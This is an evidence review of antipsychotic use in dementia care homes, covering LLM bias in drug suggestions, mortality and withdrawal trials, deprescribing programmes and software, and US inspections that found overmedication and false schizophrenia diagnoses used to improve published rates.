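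*Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports in its summary that the models were more likely to propose inferior treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. Their diagnoses showed less bias, with most scores at 1.5 or below. This matters for medication because a developer who checked only the diagnoses for bias would have missed the larger bias in the proposed treatments. The study used ten cases and two raters, so it can show that such bias occurs but not how often it would affect real patients.

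Perlis and colleagues ran a larger comparison in their bipolar cases, which shows how hard small differences are to interpret. With the guideline, GPT-4 Turbo ranked the experts' top drug first for 53.2% of white men and 48.4% of Black women, a statistically significant gap. But it also included a poor drug more often for white men (13.2% against 10.4%), so it is not obvious which group fared worse. The gap in top choices is 12 answers out of 250 per group. Because the researchers repeated each case five times per group on the model's least random setting, those 12 answers could come from as few as three cases. Perlis and colleagues suggest the gap may be a false positive.

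Evidence on income and class is also mixed. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to Flathers and colleagues, the models varied in how often they suggested urgent care, invasive treatment and mental health services depending on the patient's demographic and economic details. By contrast, an earlier test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on depression, described in *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making*, found no significant difference in treatment between blue-collar and white-collar workers. French doctors in an earlier study had tended to offer upper-class patients therapy along with drugs and working-class patients drugs alone.

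The comparison with doctors is important because a biased model could still be fairer than the care it replaces. Doctors could also make care unequal while using a model with no measurable bias, if they follow its advice for some patients and overrule it for others. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, found conflicting results on race across 11 studies of different models and tasks. A general finding about whether language models are biased is therefore of little use to a clinic. The clinic needs to test the model it has bought on matched cases involving the drugs it prescribes, and to count poor choices separately from failures to pick the best option.

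### Dementia, pressure for a drug and decisions to stop

Neither Perlis and colleagues nor Flathers and colleagues included a patient with dementia, so their results don't cover a care-home resident whose night staff want medication to settle him. Flathers and colleagues' method would adapt well to this case. Researchers could keep the resident's symptoms fixed and vary whether the request comes from a night nurse, his daughter or a doctor, and whether a note says somebody has checked him for pain. The reference answer would be easier to agree on than in bipolar depression, because under US guidance homes are already expected to look for causes such as pain first. Researchers would count how often a model names an antipsychotic before asking about such causes, and whether it does so more often when the nurse makes the request.

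Testing how models respond to pressure from users requires several turns, because people who want a particular drug seldom stop at one question. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, built such a test for patients who favour a particular diagnosis. The same design could cover someone who asks for a benzodiazepine, hears about the alternatives and asks again. The benzodiazepine warnings that Flathers and colleagues counted came in reply to a single polite question, so models may not keep giving them when a user asks repeatedly.

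Both tests of drug choice also scored which drug a model named and left the rest of the prescription largely unexamined. Perlis and colleagues' cases listed patients' other illnesses and medicines, so interactions may have made some choices poor, but the paper does not report them separately. Flathers and colleagues recorded when an answer gave a dose but did not check whether the dose was right, and they list doses and side effects among their next steps. A model that named the right drug in every case in either study could still tell a patient to stop an antidepressant overnight. Advice on stopping should therefore be tested with its own cases, such as a patient who has taken an antidepressant for years, feels well and wants to come off it.

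## Trials and cohort studies of antipsychotics in care homes

The antidepressant trials and the tests using written cases largely left out people with dementia, but researchers have studied antipsychotics in this group for decades. The drugs modestly reduce aggression but raise the risk of death. Most of the disagreement is about the size of these effects and about which residents should still get a short course.

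### Deaths in the placebo-controlled trials

The main warning from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Deaths with Antipsychotics in Elderly Patients with Behavioral Disturbances* (April 2005), describes 17 placebo-controlled trials of four newer antipsychotics in 5,106 older people with dementia. In 15 of the trials, deaths were more common on the drug than on placebo. Overall, mortality was 1.6 to 1.7 times as high, and most of the deaths were from heart problems or infections such as pneumonia. Because the increase appeared in three chemically different groups of drugs, FDA concluded that all the newer antipsychotics probably share it. The agency asked manufacturers to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, and extended it to older antipsychotics in 2008. FDA's *Information for Healthcare Professionals* says doctors should discuss the risk with patients, families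 and caregivers.

Schneider, Dagerman and Insel published a separate analysis of 15 trials later in 2005. In trials that typically lasted 8 to 12 weeks, 118 of 3,353 patients taking an antipsychotic died (3.5%), compared with 40 of 1,757 taking a placebo (2.3%). That is about one extra death for every 80 to 100 people treated. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Risk of death with atypical antipsychotic drug treatment for dementia* describes the analysis as likely to be reliable and notes that 78% of the participants lived in nursing homes, so the result applies directly to nursing home residents. The trials of each drug included too few deaths to show a significant increase for any of the four on its own. A doctor can therefore correctly say that risperidone's own trials did not prove an excess of deaths, but this is weak evidence that the drug is safe.

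An extra risk of about 1% over ten weeks may be acceptable for someone in great distress. But many residents take these drugs for much longer, and short trials cannot show whether the risk keeps accumulating. *The dementia antipsychotic withdrawal trial (DART-AD)* (2009) examined longer use by randomising 165 people with Alzheimer's disease in UK care facilities, all already taking an antipsychotic, to continue it for 12 months or switch to a placebo.

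| Time since the start | Alive, continued the drug | Alive, switched to placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 70% | 77% |
| 24 months | 46% | 71% |
| 36 months | 30% | 59% |

The alarming later figures are the least certain. Only 128 people started their assigned treatment, and the difference at 12 months could easily be due to chance. The trial did not control what doctors prescribed after the first year, when most of the difference emerged. Over the whole follow-up, people assigned to placebo died at 0.58 times the rate of those assigned to continue, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.95, so the benefit of stopping could be very large or quite small. Most of the drugs were older ones, such as thioridazine and chlorpromazine.

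### Other harms, and why cohort studies may overstate them

Cohort studies follow people who did or did not receive a drug in ordinary care. They can be large enough to detect harms that trials miss, but they do not assign treatment at random. In *Multiple adverse outcomes associated with antipsychotic use in people with dementia*, Mok, Carr and colleagues (2024) used the records of 173,910 people with dementia in England, 35,339 of whom started an antipsychotic. They matched each new user with up to 15 people who were not taking one. The study was not limited to care-home residents and did not examine deaths.

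The table gives the share of people who had each problem within 90 days of starting. The hazard ratio compares the rate of events during current use with the rate among non-users.

| Problem | Users | Non-users | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4.48% | 1.49% | 2.19 |
| Fracture | 1.88% | 1.42% | 1.43 |
| Stroke | 1.74% | 1.04% | 1.61 |
| Acute kidney injury | 1.46% | 0.74% | 1.72 |
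| Heart failure | 1.15% | 0.74% | 1.27 |
| Heart attack | 0.46% | 0.33% | 1.28 |
| Blood clot in a vein | 0.39% | 0.26% | 1.62 |

Pneumonia stands out in absolute terms, with three extra cases per 100 people in three months. Blood clots have a similar hazard ratio to stroke but add only about one case per 800 people. Mok and colleagues also suggest there might be one extra case of pneumonia for every nine patients treated over 180 days. That seems too high, because the figure matches the difference in rates per *year* of follow-up, whereas the paper's 180-day risks (6.72% and 2.89%) imply one extra case for every 26 patients.

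Cohort studies may exaggerate the harm of antipsychotics, mainly because doctors tend to give these drugs to sicker people. Suppose an antipsychotic has no effect on pneumonia. Of 1,000 residents, 200 are frail and have a 10% risk of pneumonia, while 800 are sturdier and have a 2% risk. If doctors prescribe the drug to half of the frail residents and an eighth of the others, about 6% of residents on the drug would get pneumonia, compared with 3% of those not on it.

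| | Frail | Sturdier | Expected cases of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the drug | 100 | 100 | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Not taking it | 100 | 700 | 24 of 800 (3%) |

The drug appears to double the risk even though it has no effect. Mok and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating each person's chance of being given an antipsychotic, based on age, illnesses, other drugs and similar facts, and then reweighting the groups so that they matched. This method can correct only for facts in the records, and the researchers did not know why doctors had prescribed the drug, which is probably the most important fact.

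Some of this bias seems to have remained. In the first week of treatment, the hazard ratio for pneumonia was 9.99, which is hard to believe as a drug effect. Pneumonia often appears as delirium in older people, so some doctors may have prescribed an antipsychotic for the confusion before anyone diagnosed the infection. For fractures, the paper cites a study in which falls and fractures were more common in the two weeks before treatment than after it began. *Post-graduate CME*, a review for psychiatrists, describes a study of 10,615 patients with dementia in which 23% to 29% of those starting an antipsychotic died within a year, compared with 15% of those starting another psychiatric drug. The review suggests that dementia severe enough to need an antipsychotic may itself have a worse prognosis.

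As a check, Mok and colleagues looked at appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation, which antipsychotics should not cause, and found no increase during current use. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only 19 such cases among users in the first 180 days, and neither illness has much to do with frailty or delirium, so the check could have missed the most important bias. Stronger support comes from the hazard ratio for pneumonia, which was still 2.03 between the second and sixth months, long after an undiagnosed infection would have become obvious. Pneumonia was also a common cause of death in the randomised trials. The drugs probably do cause pneumonia, though perhaps less often than the table suggests.

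### Who benefits from a short course

Antipsychotics help some people with dementia. *The Use of Antipsychotic Drugs for Treating Behavioral Symptoms in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review, reports that risperidone at 2 mg a day reduced scores on an aggression scale by 1.5 points more than placebo. The difference for psychosis at 1 mg was statistically significant but only 0.14. In CATIE-AD, a 36-week trial of 421 outpatients, patients taking risperidone or olanzapine lost more cognitive ability than those taking a placebo. A few people can improve greatly even when the average benefit is small. For a resident who believes every night that strangers are coming to kill him, even a modest chance of relief may justify the risk.

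The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) supports antipsychotics in dementia only for people who are at risk of harming themselves or others, or whose agitation, delusions or hallucinations cause them severe distress. It recommends the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time, with a reassessment after six weeks. The American Psychiatric Association's guideline, summarised by Yohanna (2017), similarly limits the drugs to symptoms that are severe, dangerous or very distressing to the patient, and neither guideline includes disturbance to staff among its criteria.

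*A consensus guideline for antipsychotic drug use for dementia in care homes* advises stopping antipsychotics after 12 weeks, with exceptions under strict conditions. In 2015, Australia's regulator restricted the use of risperidone for dementia to people with Alzheimer's dementia and to a maximum of 12 weeks, according to Kalisch Ellett, Moffat and colleagues (2019) in *Reduction in Use of Risperidone for Dementia in Australia Following Changed Guidelines*. The US FDA had approved no antipsychotic for behavioural symptoms of dementia when it issued its 2005 warning, but it approved brexpiprazole for agitation in Alzheimer's disease in 2023.

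### The risk of relapse after stopping

*Systematic review and meta‐analysis of antipsychotic discontinuation in dementia* (Roche, Naran and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine randomised trials with 682 patients. Those who stopped antipsychotics were about 1.5 times as likely to relapse as those who continued, but the absolute risks differed greatly between two kinds of trial. Some trials recruited people who had taken an antipsychotic for a long time. Others gave everyone a new drug, selected those who improved, and randomised them to continue or stop.

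| Patients | Relapsed after stopping | Relapsed while continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term users | 10.7% | 6.4% |
| People who had recently improved on the drug | 54.9% | 33.1% |

Stopping caused about four extra relapses per 100 long-term users and about 22 per 100 recent responders. A resident whose weeks of terror have only recently eased on risperidone has good reason to be cautious about stopping, while one who has taken it for three years because nobody reconsidered the order will most likely manage without it. The severity of symptoms probably matters too. In an earlier trial of 100 people, those with mild symptoms tended to do well after switching to placebo, but those with more severe symptoms were more likely to develop marked behavioural problems.

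The relapse figures are rough. Six of the nine papers did not define relapse, so Roche and colleagues counted people who left the trial because their behaviour worsened or who needed a rescue drug. None of the trials reduced the dose over more than two weeks, so some of the relapses may have been withdrawal symptoms. There were four extra relapses per 100 long-term users who stopped. In DART-AD, seven more people per 100 were alive at one year among those who stopped than among those who continued. Both numbers are imprecise and come from different groups of patients, but together they support a supervised attempt to stop for most long-term users.

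### WHELD, RedUSe and the danger of reviewing drugs alone

Antipsychotics should usually be stopped, but homes also need to know how to look after residents afterwards. Ballard, Orrell and colleagues (2020), in *Improving mental health and reducing antipsychotic use in people with dementia in care homes*, report two trials of WHELD, a British programme based on training staff in person-centred care, which starts from what each resident needs and enjoys. In the first trial, all 16 homes received the training, and the researchers tested the addition of antipsychotic reviews, social interaction with pleasant activities, and exercise. According to the trial's protocol, *Feasibility study of an optimised person-centred intervention to improve mental health*, each of the eight possible combinations of these additions went to two homes.

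Drug review reduced antipsychotic use, but in homes that had the review without the social programme, residents' behavioural and psychological symptoms were worse than in homes that had neither. Adding the social programme removed this disadvantage, and homes with both also had fewer deaths. Only four homes had the review without the social programme, so a change of manager or an outbreak of illness in one of them could have affected the comparison.

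The result makes sense, however. If a man shouts because he is lonely or in pain, the antipsychotic quietens him without removing the cause. When the drug is stopped, the shouting returns, and staff are still too busy to sit with him. They may respond by keeping him in his room, which makes him lonelier, or by asking for a different sedative. Mok and colleagues note that doctors have been prescribing antidepressants, benzodiazepines and epilepsy drugs instead of antipsychotics. A home can therefore meet a target for antipsychotic use while its residents are no better off.

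The second trial, described in *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life*, tested a combined version for nine months in 69 homes, which included staff training, social interaction and guidance on antipsychotics. *Key Intervention Categories to Provide Person-Centered Dementia Care*, a review that includes this trial of 847 residents, reports improvements in quality of life, agitation, other symptoms and the quality of staff's interactions with residents, but not in antipsychotic use. Use was already low in both groups, which left little room for a reduction. Care that makes residents less agitated may mainly prevent new prescriptions, and a nine-month trial is not well suited to measuring that. NIHR, the UK body that funded the research, notes that the programme's longer-term effects still need study.

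RedUSe (Reducing Use of Sedatives), in Australia, focuses more directly on prescribing. *An Internet-Based Method for Extracting Nursing Home Resident Sedative Medication Data* describes its steps. The project first audits sedative use across the whole home. At an interactive training session, staff then see how their home compares with the average. A "champion nurse" and the pharmacist draw up a review plan for each resident taking a sedative, and the prescriber decides what to do. The team repeats the whole cycle after three months, and repeats the audit and training after six.

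*Expansion of the reducing use of sedatives (RedUSe) project* (Westbury, Peterson and Bindoff, 2014) reports that, in a controlled trial in 25 homes, the programme significantly reduced the use of antipsychotics and benzodiazepines and doubled the number of dose reductions. The rate of new sedative prescriptions was a quarter of that in the control homes. This is perhaps the most valuable result, because a resident who never starts the drug cannot relapse when it is stopped. These results all measure prescribing, and the WHELD trial is a reason not to assume that residents also felt better.

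The Australian government later paid to expand RedUSe to 150 homes. *PRN Medicines Management for Psychotropic Medicines in Long-Term Care Settings* describes the evaluation, which covered 12,157 people, compared prescribing over time and checked whether doctors substituted other drugs. Comparisons over time are weaker evidence because prescribing also changes for other reasons. In *Trends in Falls and Medicine Use in Australian Long‐Term Care, 2014–2022*, a study of 8,298 residents, antipsychotic use started to fall in early 2019 and stopped falling in 2021. The fall began soon after the government set up a public inquiry into aged care, so a programme that began in 2019 would have looked effective even if it did nothing.

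### Software that prompts doctors to stop drugs

MedSafer is a Canadian program that compares a patient's drugs and diagnoses with a set of rules and lists the drugs that a doctor might stop. *Medication Deprescribing in Patients Receiving Hemodialysis* describes the rules as a curated set based on deprescribing guidelines, so the program does not learn from past prescriptions. Its reports rank the drugs by likely harm and explain how to taper those that can cause withdrawal.

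McDonald, Estey and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Decision Support for Deprescribing in Older Adults Living in Long-Term Care*, tested the MedSafer software among 725 residents of five homes in New Brunswick, 63% of whom had dementia. All the homes began with their usual quarterly medication reviews and then, in random order, started receiving MedSafer's reports at those reviews. Doctors stopped or reduced at least one potentially inappropriate drug for 12.7% of residents during usual care and 36.4% with the software.

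The difference of almost 24 percentage points probably overstates the software's effect. In this design, the usual-care data come mostly from the early months and the software data mostly from the later ones, so anything else that changed during the study affects the comparison. Comparing homes within the same three months gives a much smaller difference.

| Three-month period | Usual care | With MedSafer |
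|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | – |
| 2 | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| 4 | – | 29.3% |

Deprescribing rose tenfold between the first two periods in homes that did not yet have the software. The study ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed some assessments and may explain part of the rise. After adjusting for the period and other factors, McDonald and colleagues estimate that the software multiplied the odds of deprescribing by 1.58 (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.34). Without adjustment, the figure would be about 3.9. The software therefore seems to work, but much less well than the unadjusted results suggest. Doctors stopped or reduced antipsychotics for 7 of 172 users (4.1%) under usual care and 39 of 165 (23.6%) with the software. These figures are also unadjusted, so they may overstate the effect, and the researchers did not design the trial to test individual types of drug.

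Residents also fell more often in the MedSafer phase, with adjusted odds 1.77 times as high (confidence interval 1.15 to 2.71). Delirium and physical restraint were more common too, though the numbers were small or the difference was not significant after adjustment. McDonald and colleagues suggest that less sedated residents may have moved around more, that homes were short of staff in the pandemic, and that residents grew older during the study. If the first explanation is right, some of the falls happened because residents were more awake, a risk many of them might accept. But homes would also need more staff on duty when they reduce sedatives, much as the first WHELD trial suggests.

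The trial did not report whether residents were happier or calmer, or whether doctors later restarted the drugs. An ethics committee had waived individual consent for the software because its suggestions followed existing guidelines. The waiver is reasonable for a prompt to doctors, but stopping a drug can harm a resident too, and the resident or a representative should have a say in that decision.

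### AI that looks for pain

Untreated pain is one of the most common causes of behavioural symptoms that a home should rule out before anyone requests an antipsychotic. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* (2026) cites an Australian study that identified pain in 65.6% of people referred to a specialist service for behavioural symptoms of dementia. Those in pain had more frequent and more severe symptoms, including aggression. These were difficult cases that homes had referred for help, so the share among all agitated residents may be lower.

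PainChek is a phone app for assessing pain in people who cannot reliably describe it. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* (2026) explains that the app scores 42 signs. The AI looks for nine facial movements, and a member of staff fills in a checklist for the other 33, such as sounds, movements and changes in behaviour. The assessment is therefore mostly structured observation by staff, which may be a strength because it makes them look at the resident for a few minutes.

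*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports on 103 US nursing home residents assessed by two raters, one using PainChek and the other an existing observation scale. The raters agreed in 92.7% of cases with no pain, 69.1% with mild pain, 75% with moderate pain and 83.3% with severe pain. Two of the five authors work for PainChek. The abstract describes the app's facial ratings as "objective", but two raters can agree and both be wrong about what the resident felt. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (2025), a study of hospital patients with dementia, also found good reliability and validity but left open how the tool would fit into staff's routines.

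None of this shows that residents receive better treatment. In 2021, *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* noted that no study had evaluated the app's effect on clinical outcomes, and the two 2025 studies also tested measurement, not outcomes. The 2026 study of 2.1 million assessments is observational, so its size does not help show whether treatment improves. A useful trial would randomly assign some homes to check for pain with the app before any request for an antipsychotic, and then measure painkiller use, antipsychotic use and episodes of distress.

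Such a trial should also include residents who already take an antipsychotic. These drugs can stiffen the face and make people drowsy, so the app might miss pain in residents whose pain was mistaken for agitation. This is a plausible concern rather than a finding, but it is a reason to check for pain before the first dose.

### What a model would learn from past prescribing

If a developer trained a model on care-home records to recommend what doctors usually do, it would learn to continue antipsychotics, judging by audits of those records. *Geriatric Choosing Wisely choice of recommendations in France*, a French audit, found that 197 of 518 nursing-home residents with dementia (38%) were taking an antipsychotic and that staff had tried to withdraw it in only 32 cases. The main reason clinicians gave for continuing was that they had extended an earlier prescription without re-evaluating it.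 A program that always recommended "continue" would have matched practice for 165 of the 197 residents, or 84%. In the usual-care phase of the MedSafer trial, a program that never suggested reducing an antipsychotic would have matched practice for 96% of residents taking one.

A developer could report either figure as a high agreement rate. The model would probably also learn to start an antipsychotic when a resident shouts at night, but could not learn to look for pain that nobody had recorded. This is an inference from the audits and from how such models work, since neither study trained a model. A developer could avoid part of the problem by using rules drawn from guidelines, as MedSafer does, or by training on what happens when people stop taking the drugs.

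*Off‐Label Antipsychotic Withdrawal in People With Intellectual Disabilities* presents a prediction model built from studies in which participants tried to come off antipsychotics, so the model learns from attempts to stop rather than from doctors' habits. One of those studies contributed only 43 people. A similar model for dementia would also have little data, since the nine trials in Roche and colleagues' review included a total of only 359 people who stopped.

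## Inspections and official figures on overmedication in care homes

Trials can show how antipsychotics affect people with dementia, but not why a particular home uses them. Inspectors can find out by reading residents' records, watching staff at work, and interviewing nurses, doctors and relatives. Official statistics cover far more homes but depend largely on what the homes report, and some US homes have recorded false diagnoses to improve their figures.

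### The US rules

The Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987 covers homes that take payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the two main US public health insurance programmes. It bans staff from using restraints, including drugs, for discipline or convenience when no medical symptom requires them. According to Human Rights Watch, which investigated antipsychotic use in US nursing homes in 2016 and 2017, the Act also gives residents the right to be fully informed about their treatment in advance and to refuse it without penalty.

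Federal regulations also require a home to try approaches other than drugs, alongside gradual dose reductions, unless there is a clinical reason not to. Under the inspectors' guidance, a home should attempt a reduction twice in the first year, in different quarters, and once a year after that. The regulations require a pharmacist to review each resident's drugs at least monthly, and the resident's doctor must act on the pharmacist's recommendations or write down why not.

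As-needed orders for psychotropic drugs have stricter limits because they let staff decide when to give a dose. These orders expire after 14 days. The prescriber can extend most of them by recording a reason and a time limit, but can renew an order for an antipsychotic only after evaluating the resident again. The 14-day limit does not apply to a drug ordered for every night, although the resident will probably take more of it than if it were ordered as needed.

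### Forty inspections

In March 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) published two reports on antipsychotics in nursing homes. Both draw on the same 40 inspections, which CMS carried out between 2018 and 2021 to examine dementia care or schizophrenia diagnoses. According to the first report, *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), OIG obtained 78 inspection reports and picked 40, partly by whether inspectors had cited the home for inappropriate antipsychotic use.

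Because of how the homes were selected, the inspections cannot be used to estimate how common the problems are. The United States has about 15,000 nursing homes, and OIG could have found 40 homes with these problems whether misuse was rare or widespread. The inspections also predate the 2025 changes to the guidance. They are still good evidence that these violations happen, of the reasons staff give for them, and of how several safeguards can fail for the same resident. HHS OIG's separate *Nationwide Analysis of Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* may better indicate the scale of the problems.

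Some staff said that the drugs made their work easier. One director of nursing called medication "fastest and easiest". A psychiatrist said that a resident on monthly injections would do fine without them, but that the home lacked the staff to deal with his behaviour. A home in Pennsylvania gave an antipsychotic to a woman over 100 who carried dolls and talked happily about her "babies". A home in Virginia gave one to a woman because she yelled at night. Her family said she yelled when nobody answered her call light. The same home medicated a man who kept trying to get back into bed after staff had put him in his wheelchair.

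In other cases, illness probably explained the behaviour. A doctor raised one man's dose because the man seemed more agitated, and staff then found he had pneumonia. He came back from hospital much improved, even singing, but nobody reconsidered the higher dose.

The table gives one example of how each safeguard failed.

| Safeguard | What happened at one home |
|---|---|
| Trying other approaches first | A woman disliked the shower spray and was calmer when staff poured water from a cup. The home left the cup out of her care plan and gave her an antipsychotic. |
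| Limits on as-needed doses | Nurses gave a man of 88 an extra dose nearly every night without assessing him, to "keep it smooth sailing". |
| Gradual dose reduction | A woman of 84 stayed on the same dose for two years, the last seven months without any concerning behaviour. |
| Monthly pharmacist review | In six separate reviews, a pharmacist failed to flag an antipsychotic that no diagnosis or symptom justified. |
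| The doctor's response | A medical director received five recommendations to reduce a resident's dose, did not reduce it and gave no reason. |
| Following the doctor's orders | Nurses gave a man of 87 twice the ordered dose for a month after a physician had reduced it. |
| Drug interaction alerts | Staff did not act properly on a warning that an antipsychotic and an antibiotic could together disturb a man's heart rhythm. |

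Adding reviewers did not always improve protection. At one home, the medical director and the pharmacist both thought the psychiatrist was tracking dose reductions, so nobody tracked them. A medical director in Mississippi signed monthly order summaries without reading them. He was also the attending physician for most of the residents, so he was supervising his own prescribing. Anyone designing human review of prescribing software should expect the same problems and require reviewers to record what they checked and decided.

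CMS replied that its own inspectors had found these cases and already dealt with them. This is partly fair, since one home stopped a resident's unjustified antipsychotic only after an inspection. But inspectors cannot help residents in homes they do not reach. CMS says its inspection budget has been almost flat since 2015, and that even the increase it requested for 2026 would pay for only 65% of the inspections it must carry out across all types of provider.

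OIG also recommended that CMS make sure medical directors and pharmacists carry out their responsibilities, for example by training them. CMS rejected both recommendations because it has authority over homes, not individual clinicians. OIG lists all four recommendations from the first report as unimplemented.

### How a false diagnosis hides a drug

Since 2012, CMS has published the percentage of each home's long-stay residents (those there for more than 100 days) who receive an antipsychotic. Since 2015, this figure has also counted towards the home's star rating, which families use to compare homes. The figure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, for whom antipsychotics are an accepted treatment. Until January 2026, CMS took its data on both drug use and diagnoses from assessments that the homes filled in themselves.

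Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents and 20 of them take an antipsychotic, so its published rate is 20%. Staff then record schizophrenia for eight of the 20. CMS removes those eight from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the rate becomes 12 out of 92, or 13%. All 20 residents are still taking the drug. More generally, if *a* of *n* residents take an antipsychotic and staff relabel *r* of them,

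published rate = (*a* − *r*) / (*n* − *r*)

HHS OIG's second report, *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), describes a home whose antipsychotic rate, which excludes residents with schizophrenia, fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years while staff systematically added schizophrenia diagnoses. If a home with 100 residents began at 80% and nobody stopped taking antipsychotics, staff would have to add a schizophrenia diagnosis for 79 of the 80 to reach 5%.

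Staff and inspectors described several ways that homes recorded false schizophrenia diagnoses. A nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of records in one day. Some homes changed assessments they had already sent to CMS and blamed data entry errors. At two homes, company officials told staff to use a "schizophrenia umbrella" of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, coma and alcoholism. One medical director called schizoaffective disorder, which counts as schizophrenia in the assessments, "a wastebasket diagnosis". Pharmacists who were supposed to question unjustified drugs also accepted the false diagnoses.

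Some homes had electronic records that flagged anyone taking an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis, which prompted nurses to add one. Software that checks drugs against recorded diagnoses would then approve the prescription, and a model trained on the records would overestimate how often people develop schizophrenia in their eighties, although it usually appears in the teens or early adulthood. An auditor could catch much of this by looking for diagnoses that staff added after the resident started the drug. A similar alert could be a useful safety check if staff responded by asking whether the resident needed the drug.

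False diagnoses also harm residents directly. Homes treated people with dementia as if they had schizophrenia and did not offer them suitable dementia care. Staff sometimes attributed symptoms of infection to schizophrenia before anyone had examined the resident properly. PALTmed (2026), a medical society for long-term care, opposes giving patients other diagnoses to justify medication, but clinicians may find it hard to refuse an instruction from their employer. At one home, staff said the director of nursing refused to sign off assessments until they added the diagnoses.

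### How much of the decline was real

It is unclear how much relabelling contributed to the fall in the official rate. AARP's *8 in 10 Nursing Home Residents Given Psychiatric Drugs, Report Finds* describes a 2022 OIG study, which found that between 2015 and 2019 there was a tripling in the number of residents whom homes reported as having schizophrenia but whose Medicare claims showed no such diagnosis. The Lown Institute cites a New York Times finding that the share of residents with a schizophrenia diagnosis had risen by 70% since 2012.

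Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* describes contrary evidence from Theresa Shireman of Brown University, who studied new diagnoses that would exclude a resident with dementia from the measure. She found that neither the start of CMS's dementia care programme in 2012 nor the inclusion of the measure in star ratings in 2015 was associated with an increase in these diagnoses.

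Both findings could be right. According to AARP, the unsupported diagnoses were concentrated in 99 homes, fewer than 1% of the total. Relabelling could therefore be flagrant in those homes but barely affect a national trend. CMS can find such homes fairly easily by comparing its own records.

OIG's 2022 study, which counted prescriptions regardless of diagnosis, found that the share of older long-stay residents prescribed an antipsychotic fell from 31% in 2011 to 22% in 2019. Over the same period, the share taking anticonvulsants (epilepsy drugs) rose from 28% to 40%, and the share taking at least one psychotropic drug stayed at about 80%. Some of the anticonvulsants may have been for pain or seizures, but the pattern is what one would expect if homes were substituting them for antipsychotics. A regulator should therefore track all psychotropic drugs, even if it sets targets for only one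 class.

### Consent in practice

Human Rights Watch visited 109 homes in six states and interviewed 323 people, including 74 residents. A former administrator said that to obtain consent, staff would call a relative, say that a drug was going to help, play down the risks and mention that they had already started it. A current director of nursing said that staff told the family while they were processing the order. An 81-year-old man in Texas said that staff threatened to remove him from the home when he asked not to be given the drugs.

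The researchers mostly chose homes with above-average antipsychotic use and could not see most residents' medical records. Their interviews, like the 40 inspections, therefore show how consent fails but not how often. The findings of the two investigations agree. OIG's second report quotes relatives who did not know about a resident's new schizophrenia diagnosis. It also quotes a court-appointed guardian who had not known about a 78-year-old woman's diagnosis and had to report on her the following month.

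CMS told OIG that inspectors must now cite a home that has no record of getting informed consent before starting a psychotropic drug or raising the dose. A signed form is one acceptable record. This is an improvement, but a home could still obtain a signature after the kind of phone call the administrator described. Inspectors would learn more by comparing the date of the conversation with the date of the first dose and by asking the family what staff told them.

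Human Rights Watch found that inspectors had classed almost all recent antipsychotic violations as causing "no actual harm", which limited the fines. A new consent rule will not deter homes much if inspectors record no harm when a home sedates someone for months without consent.

### Audits, claims data and current rates

Seitz (2023) reported for the Associated Press that CMS would begin checking schizophrenia diagnoses at selected homes in January 2023. The auditors examine records remotely, and CMS lowers the star rating of homes whose records are inaccurate. CMS does not publish the findings, although HHS OIG wants it to. CMS cites a maximum penalty of $1,000 for knowingly certifying a false assessment and $5,000 for causing someone else to do so, but OIG can impose much larger penalties. OIG lists all three recommendations from its second report as unimplemented.

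CMS has also changed its measure of antipsychotic use, which now adds insurance claims to the homes' assessments, according to its *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025). A schizophrenia diagnosis excludes a resident from the measure only if claims support it, and antipsychotic use counts if it appears in claims at any time in the quarter, not just in the seven days before an assessment. On the data available in 2025, the change raised the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. The new measure took effect on the public website in January 2026.

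Different counts give quite different rates. The table includes the official trend from CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* and a New York Times analysis that Advisory Board (2021) summarises.

| Count | Who is included | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old CMS measure | Long-stay residents without an excluding diagnosis | Late 2011 | 23.9% |
| Old CMS measure | The same | April–June 2025 | 14.2% |
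| New CMS measure | Long-stay residents without an excluding diagnosis that claims support | Announced June 2025 | 16.98% |
| OIG, from claims | Long-stay residents aged 65 or over, any diagnosis | 2019 | 22% |
| New York Times | Residents with any diagnosis | 2021 | At least 21% |

The new method also counts drugs that residents took outside the seven-day window, so the gap between 14.64% and 16.98% does not measure cheating. A home whose published rate rose in January 2026 may not have changed its prescribing. The 22% figure is higher partly because OIG counted anyone with a claim at any time in the year.

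The new measure also has problems. Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* explains that if a resident returns from hospital with an order for an antipsychotic and the pharmacy fills it before the home can cancel it, she counts as a user even if she never takes a tablet. Some members of an expert panel had raised this problem in advance, according to Acumen's *Refinement of the Nursing Home (NH) Antipsychotic Medication Measures TEP Summary Report* (2023). CMS then found that it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia. It planned to correct this in April 2026, according to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*.

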